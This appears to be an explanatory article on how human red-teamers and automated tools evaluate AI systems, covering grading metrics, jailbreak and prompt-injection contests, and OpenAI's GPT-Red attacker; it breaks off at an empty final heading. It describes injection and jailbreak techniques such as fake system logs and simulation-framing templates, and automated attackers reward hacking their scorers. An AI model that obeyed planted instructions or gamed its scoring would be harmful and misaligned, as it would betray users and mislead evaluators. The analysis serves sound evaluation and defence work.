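# What skilled human evaluators catch that automated AI evaluation misses

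## How people and machines test AI systems, and how their findings are compared

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how often it goes wrong and what harm could follow. Developers test a model before they release it, and government institutes, independent groups and companies that plan to build on it also run their own tests. Skilled professionals do part of this work. For example, security researchers attack a chatbot, doctors read its medical advice and programmers review its code. Much of the rest is automated, with programs and other AI models writing test inputs, submitting them by the thousand and scoring the responses.

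Experts are slow and expensive, so it matters what machines would miss if they did all the testing. Researchers have published a fair number of direct comparisons between the two, but the results are easy to misread because researchers use the same words for different quantities and often treat two separate jobs as one.

Finding a failure, which means producing an input that makes the system misbehave, takes different skills from judging whether an output is a failure. Someone skilled at tricking chatbots may get one to describe a chemical synthesis without knowing whether the synthesis would work. A chemist would know, but might not have been able to get the chatbot to describe it. The same problem arises in automated testing, where an automated attacker may have a high success rate because the automated scorer counts harmless answers as harmful.

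### Finding failures

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find how it fails before others do. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with outside experts, from its tests of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 to those of its o1 models. The paper describes past practice, but the steps are a useful template.

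OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most and recruit testers to match. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking, while for DALL-E 3 they gave more weight to misinformation and bias in images. Next they choose which version of the model to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the raw model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. A later version shows whether the safeguards work. The testers receive instructions and explore the model through either the ordinary product or programmatic access. Each tester records the prompts, the outputs, the type of harm and how serious it seemed. Staff then sort the findings into those that break an existing policy and those that no policy covers, for which someone has to decide whether to write one.

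Two of the findings reported by Ahmad and colleagues show the appeal of the method. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testers of DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexual images. However, the company selected these successes and gave no count of what the same experts missed.

In automated red-teaming, a program or model writes the attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes one method. A language model brainstorms goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and another model, the attacker, writes prompts to reach each goal. Moderation models and goal-specific rules score the result. The attacker receives a reward when an attack works, plus a further reward when the attack differs from its earlier ones. OpenAI added the diversity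 reward because automated attackers of the time tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that failed. That assessment predates GPT-Red, an automated attacker that outscored human red-teamers.

Other automated methods search for attacks themselves but start from a fixed list of goals, which people often choose. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) built a standard list of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to test 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defences. The team wrote the list mostly by hand. They had GPT-4 condense the use policies of four AI companies, and then several team members wrote the behaviours themselves. *ProEval* (2026) observes that several other well-known automated attackers also often depend on harmful behaviours that people have specified.

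Experts and machines also work in sequence. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those its red-teamers had written, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* gives cost as a reason for doing this, since expert campaigns take time and money, while a test suite made from their findings can run again on every new version. This makes later comparisons between experts and automated testing harder to interpret, because the automated suite's score partly reflects what experts had already found.

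### Judging outputs

An expert evaluator reads the task and the answer, checks the answer against professional knowledge or a reference, and judges it by some standard, often a written rubric. In a careful study, another expert rates the same material without seeing the first expert's rating.

Automated evaluation takes several forms. A test suite runs a piece of code and checks what it does. A simple program searches a chatbot's reply for phrases that signal refusal. A model grader is a language model that receives the task, the output and perhaps a reference answer or rubric, and returns a score; papers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a model grader to score answers about South Korean fire-safety law. They gave GPT-4o a question from the public, the National Fire Agency's official answer and an AI model's answer. GPT-4o had to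 return a 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official one, and a 0 otherwise, with no explanation.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when a crude phrase-matching grader scored an attack, changing only how much text the target model generated could shift the attack's measured success by up to 30%.

A grader can make two kinds of error. A missed failure is a real fault that the evaluation does not report, such as a dangerous answer that the grader passes. A false alarm is a reported fault that does not exist, such as a correct answer that the grader rejects. The term "false negative" can refer to either error, depending on what a paper counts. Chae and colleagues use it for a correct answer that the grader marked wrong, which is a false alarm, but a paper that counts harmful outputs would use it for a harmful output that the grader passed, which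 is a missed failure.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure in red-teaming is the attack success rate, but studies differ on what they divide by. Mazeika and colleagues calculate it per attempt, dividing the number of test inputs that a classifier marks as successful by the total number that a method produced for one harmful behaviour. Many other studies allow several attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as broken if any attempt worked, which gives a success rate per scenario.

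The gap between these can be enormous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). A paper could truthfully report either number for the same attacker and model.

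*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this confusion in published research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. An earlier study had reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an established one, but the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the established one had only one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

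The Microsoft-led team then took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and put each one, without any jailbreak, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but simply trying many times may explain much of what looked like clever jailbreaking.

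The formula also needs the chance for each scenario separately, because an average will mislead. Suppose nine of ten scenarios are immune and the other breaks on 20% of attempts. The average per attempt is again 2%, but 100 attempts at each scenario will break only the weak one, so the success rate per scenario is 10%, not the 87% calculated from the average. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect. As they raised the randomness of the model's answers, average success per attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, while success per scenario climbed because more requests moved from practically no chance to a small one.

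Grading errors feed into the rate as well. If a is the true success rate, then the rate that a study should expect to measure is

(share of real successes the grader catches) × a + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − a).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model, a grader that catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes will report a success rate of 60%. If the second model's style of answering changes those figures to 76% and 16%, the grader will report 46%. The grader is 80% accurate on both models, but the second looks markedly safer only because the grader makes different errors on it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two automated judges often misclassified a safe habit of the model Claude 2.1 as harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made on other models.

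A success rate also does not show whether the attacks were new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures, among other things, the number of distinct confirmed faults found per unit of time, the range of threat types they cover, whether each fault recurs on a fresh trial, and how much it differs from known attacks. Experts audit a sample of the machine's reports to estimate its rate of false alarms.

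### Agreement beyond chance

When a study says that a model grader agrees with people 88% of the time, some of that agreement comes free. If 95% of the answers in a test are fine, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, which is the score of the grader that approves everything.

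Chae and colleagues checked their fire-law grader against human raters on answers written by GPT-4o. In percentages of all answers, with row and column totals added:

| Grader's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The grader and the people agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. By chance, they would both label an answer correct 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the time and incorrect 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 55.3%. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The paper reports only the raw agreement for this pairing; the kappa here is calculated from its table.

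That is respectable, but breaking the figure down by type of error is more informative. The grader passed only about 3% of the answers that people thought wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they thought right. As a result, it put the model's accuracy at 62%, ten points below the 72% that people found. It rejected right answers mostly where the official answer was brief and the model had added correct detail. The few wrong answers it passed included generic ones that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible.

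The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who came from a school of data science and were not lawyers. They argue that they didn't need legal training because they had the official answer and the relevant statutes in front of them, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88). They may be right, but the 0.74 still measures agreement with careful lay readers who had an answer key. A fire-safety lawyer might have caught errors that the key did not cover, which the grader and the raters would both have missed.

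### Counting what nobody found

False alarms are fairly easy to count because a checker can review each reported fault, but missed failures come to light only when another method finds them or a user runs into them after release. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that red-teaming had missed various faults in general-purpose models.

A model can pass a test without misbehaving and still have rare faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how likely this is for a fixed test of 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts will pass about 59% of the time, and one that misbehaves half as often will pass about 77% of the time, so a pass does little to tell them apart. The same test is adequate for more common faults, since 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a pass below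 5% if a model misbehaves once in 100 prompts.

Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign is then as reassuring as a clean run over roughly 4,400 fixed prompts for the one-in-1,000 fault. If the campaign would break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure would not be evidence that the model is safe, however high its success rate. These percentages are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real team, but they show why an attacker's skill might matter more than the number of prompts when failures are rare.

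There is also a way to estimate the misses from the overlap between two searches. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. The share of marked fish in the new catch indicates how much of the population the earlier catch had covered. Software engineers adopted this idea, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate the faults that code inspectors had not found, as *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) recounts. If one method finds n1 faults, another finds n2, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

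N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose experts find 40 faults in a system, a machine finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. The machine found half of the faults the experts found. If it also found half of all the faults, then its 60 are half the total, N, so N = 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. The two lists together contain 80 different faults, so about 40 are on neither list.

The formula assumes that the finds are independent, meaning that a fault the experts caught is exactly as likely as any other to appear on the machine's list. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applies the same formula to death records, lists the other conditions. Every case must have the same chance of capture, the population must not change between counts, and the investigators must match cases correctly across the lists. All of these conditions are doubtful in AI testing. For example, developers patch models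 between tests, and people can disagree about whether two different prompts expose one fault or two.

If the two searches are not independent, the estimate will be too low or too high, depending on how they are related. When experts and the machine both tend to find the easy faults, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. With 30 shared faults, the estimate in the invented case drops to 80, which would leave only 10 undiscovered. When they tend to search in different places, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high, rising to 240 with 10 shared faults. An automated attacker that started from experts' prompts tends to lower the estimate, while one with a quite different style of attack tends to raise it. Two lists are not enough to tell which is happening. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that a check for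 dependence always takes at least one further source.

Capture-recapture estimates how many faults remain from the overlap between inspectors' findings. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, reported that inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions and that it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and a group of experts plus one machine counts as only two. The overlap is still worth reporting. If a paper says only that the machine found 60 faults and the experts 40, readers can't tell whether the machine found all of the experts' 40 or none of them.

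### Four questions to ask of every case

Comparisons between human and machine testers depend partly on who set the scope. A fixed list of goals suits a machine and gives an expert no credit for noticing a problem that isn't on it. The list may also be poor. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests mentioned above, they found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

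Comparisons between people and machines also depend on each side's budget and access. The contest between 392 tries and one is an extreme case, but the two budgets are almost never in the same unit. People's effort is measured in hours and machines' in queries, so a study has to decide how many queries count as an hour. Access can differ too, since one side may see the model's internal workings or test a version with fewer safeguards.

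It also matters who decided what counted as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues warned that several earlier studies had scored attacks with the same metric the attacks were built to maximise, which encourages gaming the metric. A similar problem arises with code, and METR's study examined it by having software maintainers review code that had passed its automated tests.

Finally, how well a grader's agreement with an expert reflects on it depends on how much experts agree with each other. A grader that reaches a kappa of 0.6 with one doctor looks mediocre if two doctors reach 0.9 with each other, but about as good as a colleague if they also reach 0.6. Many harms, such as hate speech and stereotyping, are contested, so one expert's verdict on them is a weak standard for grading a machine. Qualified judges may also become scarcer. In 2024, OpenAI expected that as models reason better in specialised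 fields, people will need to know more to judge how risky an output is.

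## The 2025 contest in which people attacked prompt-injection defences

AI models increasingly work as agents that read a user's email, calendar or web pages and use tools to carry out requests. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material to divert the model from the user's task. For example, text hidden in a calendar entry might get an assistant to email a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of automated attack and ran a contest with over 500 human participants.

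### Fixed and adaptive attacks

For most of the 12 defences, developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested the defences with a fixed (or static) attack, a set of malicious texts or templates written in advance. An adaptive attacker observes how the defended system responds and revises the attack, and may also know how the defence works.

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. A fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time against one of these models, MetaSecAlign, while the team's search program succeeded 96% of the time.

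The team also attacked four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. The search program got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the planted text probably caused it. The program beat MELON 76% of the time when given no information about it and 95% when given full details of how it worked.

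These figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and mostly kept the benchmark its developers had used.

### How a person and a program search for an attack

According to Nasr and colleagues, all their attackers, human and automated, repeat the same four steps. Each attacker proposes an attack, scores the result, selects the attempts worth keeping and updates its approach for the next round.

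In the contest, each participant saw the user's task and the attacker's goal and wrote text to plant (propose). They submitted it and watched the agent's reasoning and tool use, after which an automatic check reported whether the attack had worked (score). They picked out their successful attempts (select) and edited the best one (update), mostly to shorten it, because a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (word fragments). The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200.

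The search program keeps a pool of candidate texts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads some earlier attempts and their results, then writes new versions (propose). The program plants each version in the target system, and another language model rates from 1 to 10 how close it came to the goal (score). The program keeps the best text in each of many categories, defined by length and diversity, so that near-copies of one attack don't fill the pool (select). It then draws a mix of strong and random candidates for the next round (update). The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

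The 1-to-10 rating matters because a plain pass or fail gives the program no way to improve while every attempt is failing. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer defence, describes an automated attacker that failed when it had no signal to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. The researchers did not count this failure as evidence that their defence was robust.

### Results of the fixed, automated and human attacks

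The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. Both came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated messages, travel bookings and office files. People succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the paper's main text gives success rates as low as 1% for the fixed attack and above 95% for the search program. People made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The full results, as shares of AgentDojo scenarios broken, depend heavily on the underlying model:

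| Model | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, search | Sandwiching, fixed | Sandwiching, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |

The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely even with no defence, so its 0% results aren't evidence that either defence worked. It was also the only model on which the search program's success rate was well below 95%. The program broke it in 75% of scenarios without a defence, so Spotlighting may have helped somewhat against the program.

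The human figures of 265 and 178 count successful submissions, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages. People also found fewer different weaknesses than these counts suggest, because the prizes encouraged contestants to resubmit a winning attack in shorter forms.

The contest's success rates per submission are hard to interpret for similar reasons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 44% worked with it. The defence seems unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or they may have resubmitted successful attacks more often on one of them. In a few other cases, including GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector, the published rate is 0.0%. If any attacks succeeded in those cases, they made up fewer than one in 2,000 submissions.

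The contrast between 100% for people and 0% for the fixed attack is therefore a poor measure of what people add to automated testing. The fixed attack was a single template from AgentDojo, and a program that revised its attacks did far better. Later work also found that fixed attacks are weak tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear excellent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks worked up to 50% of the time against a group of these defences, which included several that had done well against fixed attacks, such as PIGuard and MELON.

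Results from adaptive attacks depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

### A crowd against a single program

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the search program for 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%) within 800 queries per scenario.

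The people had a large advantage in numbers. Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, and the group succeeded if any one of them did. If 200 people each had only a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the group would have a 98% chance.

The program ran only once on each scenario. Three independent runs, each with a 69% chance of success, would break about 97% of scenarios, though the gain would be smaller if the nine it missed were much harder for it than the rest. The team saw large differences between runs and thought restarts would help significantly. Longer runs seemed less promising because the program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

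They also describe the group as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But the budget in this comparison appears to apply to each person, so 100 people making 50 attempts each would make 5,000 in total.

Comparing the program with individual people removes the advantage of numbers, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the program, and the program broke more than the other two people did. The comparison is still slightly unfair to the people, because they spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

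Some of the other conditions favoured the program. Contestants didn't know that a defence might be in place, whereas the program received a detector's confidence score whenever it attacked that detector. To earn points, contestants also had to get the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, although the main published results count only the attacker's.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated methods alone to expose every weakness. The contest supports this, since a crowd broke nine scenarios that one automated run did not. It is much weaker evidence that a skilled person can do what a program can't, because the best individual did only slightly better than the automated run. The contest also doesn't show whether people would find weaknesses that stronger programs, such as GPT-Red, would miss.

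### What kinds of attack each side found

It would help to know how people broke the nine scenarios that the program missed. A new kind of attack would be evidence for human creativity, but if people used familiar methods with more persistence, more runs of the program might have done as well.

Nasr and colleagues report that the search program tried encodings, different languages, various text formats and disguises such as fake system logs. "At a glance", they noticed no completely new strategy. They describe the human methods only in general terms, as reframing, role-playing and obfuscation, which are not new either. This leaves open whether people were more creative than the program. The contest may not have encouraged originality, since its prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack.

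The variety of attacks also matters for automated testing. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that an evaluation that omits one technique for writing injections can overstate a system's robustness, even if it adapts its other techniques well. Testing with an automated attacker that only recombines published methods could therefore overstate robustness against anyone who invents a new one.

### Checking that the successes were real

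Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting a weakness in the scoring. An automated attacker tries to maximise its score, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers didn't intend.

This happened when they tested StruQ, a defence that trains the model to ignore instructions planted in data. The attacker had to make the model output a particular phrase, and in one version of the test the attacking program could choose that phrase as well as the surrounding text. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to repeat it too. This raised the score but showed only that language models tend to continue repetitive text.

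A hand check catches false alarms of this sort, but it finds missed failures only if someone also reads the attempts the scorer rejected. The contest's automatic check sometimes made mistakes, and human judges partly made up for missed failures by ruling on appeals. Contestants had good reason to appeal against a rejection, but none to report a success wrongly credited to them.

Prompt injection is one of the easier failures to verify, because an evaluator can check whether the agent took the injected action, such as sending an email. Jailbreaks are harder to verify because someone has to judge whether the answer is really dangerous.

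### Earlier evidence from multi-turn jailbreaks

A 2024 study led by the data company Scale AI, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues), found a much larger gap between human and automated attacks than the contest did. Experienced red-teamers attacked four jailbreak defences, all built on the model Llama 3 8B, and could spread a request over many turns of conversation. The study produced a public collection of 537 successful jailbreaks.

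For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had up to 30 minutes to get the model to comply. If they succeeded only partly, a second person started again from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. Every success had to pass a human reviewer and then a GPT-4o grader. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn, and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked:

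| Defence | People, many turns | Six automated attacks combined, one turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from the developers' own tests) |

According to the paper's summary, people had success rates above 70% against defences on which automated attacks had single-digit rates. This fits LAT, on which no single automated attack exceeded 6%, and CYGNET if the developers' tests are comparable. It doesn't fit RR, which people broke only about half the time, or DERTA, against which the automated attacks did fairly well.

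Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and gave them 240 hours in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51% of 43 questions, compared with 26% for the automated attacks combined. The researchers suspected that attackers might need biosecurity expertise to do better, but didn't test this.

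The main comparison gave people many turns and automated attacks only one, so it can't separate the effect of using people from the effect of extra turns. Over 90% of the successful human attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior, and they note that it costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks.

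Later studies help to separate the two differences. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns but only 35% with one, so extra turns can help a lot even with the same attacker. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, condensed the human conversations from the Scale AI collection into single messages, which still worked 71% to 96% of the time on several other models. A successful attack may therefore not need a conversation to work, although the person may have needed one to find it. The collection also contained only attacks that had already succeeded.

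Automated attackers can now hold conversations too. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used several language models to plan an attack, conduct the conversation and revise messages that failed. They report success on up to 98.1% of harmful requests, depending on the target model. The rate was 85.5% on Llama 3 8B, the model underlying all four defences in the Scale AI study, but they attacked it without those defences.

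Automated attackers' success rates fall under stricter conditions. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limited five automated multi-turn attackers to 10 interactions per request and counted a success only if three model graders agreed. X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 77% in the paper's more generous test to 39%. On GPT-5, its rate fell from 57% to 25%, and another attacker's fell from 71% to 8%. Requiring three graders to agree may have excluded some real successes, so the stricter figures could be too low.

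The closest comparison on a single defence favours automated attacks. RR is a version of Circuit Breakers, which was also one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. In the 2024 Scale AI study, people broke RR on 52% of requests, while the six automated attacks broke it on 8%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and rewards, and their attacker broke Circuit Breakers on every request they tested. The requests may not have been the same, and the automated attacker had far more attempts. It could make 160 for each request, after reading how the defence worked, whereas the Scale AI study allowed at most three people half an hour each.

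## GPT-Red, an automated attacker that outscored human red-teamers

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other language models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for the human participants. But in a 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd of people broke nine scenarios that an automated attacker did not. GPT-Red is probably a much stronger attacker than the earlier one, but OpenAI also seems to have counted the human results differently.

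### Training by self-play

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which AI models improve by competing against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper accompanying the announcement, describes the procedure.

Each round starts with a defender model and an ordinary task for it to do as an agent, such as answering a question from a company's files. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to a stranger. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It submits a final version when it judges the attack ready or runs out of time. The program plants this version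 in the task, runs the defender and scores both models.

GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. The defender has to finish the task because a model that refused to read any email would be safe from malicious ones but useless. Both models learn from their rewards, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

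To keep GPT-Red from reward hacking, such as by rewriting parts of the defender's run that no outsider could reach, OpenAI let it change only a single tool result or a few unimportant files. OpenAI also used programs and language models to check each attack, and invalid attacks earned no reward. Some checks required the planted text to keep the format of a normal tool result or stay below a certain length. In jailbreak training, the checks rejected any attack that already contained the harmful information and only asked for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

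Wallace and colleagues call the checks highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples and give no error rate. They also report that the attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in what counted as a violation. In one exercise, the defender was told never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program treated the Chinese characters as a violation, which most people would call a false alarm.

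### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often ended up repeating one narrow class of attack. This happened because once an attacker has a method that reliably beats its only opponent, trying something different can only lower its reward.

Wallace and colleagues' solution was to use many defenders, some of them highly resistant to particular types of attack. A method that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it first probes each opponent for weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, the team replayed the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender.

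Training the defenders alongside the attacker also mattered. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating its training opponents but did worse against unfamiliar models and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, its success rate fell whenever the defenders learned to resist its current method, then recovered when it found another.

The final training run took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

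### The contest that supplied the human results

The human results come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers, including OpenAI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, edited code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent sorting a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

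Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. They chose a model, whose name the organisers had hidden, and saw its response to each attempt. When a response looked good enough, they submitted it for judging and received scores. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model grader checked whether the agent's reply had concealed the attack from the user.

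After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts. Contestants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 of those submissions succeeded. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while everyone else averaged about 80.

### What the 13% measures

In its announcement, OpenAI compares GPT-Red's success "on 84% of scenarios" with "13% for humans", which sounds as if people broke 13% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues instead describe this as a comparison of average attack success rates, but they don't say what they averaged over for people.

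The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that share for 37 scenarios, leaving out four from a pilot round. It was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, which people broke in 13 of the 37, or 35%, so the share for GPT-5.1, the target in OpenAI's comparison, must be at least 35%. The organisers' collection of successful attacks, compiled after the contest, supports this. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken the model in at least 13 scenarios.

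The 13% also can't be the success rate per attempt in the contest, because the highest rate for any model was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI may instead have used the success rate per submission, which was 12.8% (8,648 out of 67,634), but that figure covers all the models, so its closeness to 13% may be a coincidence. Or OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.1 by replaying the contest's collection of 2,679 successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they took scenarios that came with human attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The success rate of the removed attacks would be a natural human baseline. But contestants had written only about 4% of them for GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's announcement describes the human attacks as attacks on GPT-5.1, which doesn't fit a replay of attacks on other models.

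In either case, the 13% would be an average over individual human attacks, while the 84% measures the outcome after GPT-Red had searched for an attack that worked. If a scenario counts as broken when anyone broke it, the human figure is at least 35% (13 of 37 scenarios). It could be much higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only in the second of the contest's two main waves. If it faced about half of the scenarios, the figure would be around 70%.

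That figure would have the opposite bias, because it pools the efforts of many people. Most models in the contest had 130 to 160 attackers. Nasr and colleagues' contest also gave people this advantage. OpenAI's comparison, however, appears to set a thorough search by one machine against the average human attack. Neither shows how the machine compares with one skilled person given similar time.

Some contestants also wrote attacks far better than the 13% average suggests. In the collection, 44 attacks broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed these on the other models, including GPT-5.1, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Those rates should be high, because this small selection included only attacks that had already beaten the hardest target.

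A few individuals also found methods that worked widely. One person wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and small variations of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most reusable templates each came from a single contestant. A better test of whether GPT-Red beats expert red-teamers would compare it with these people's results on GPT-5.1, not with the contest average.

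### How the conditions differed

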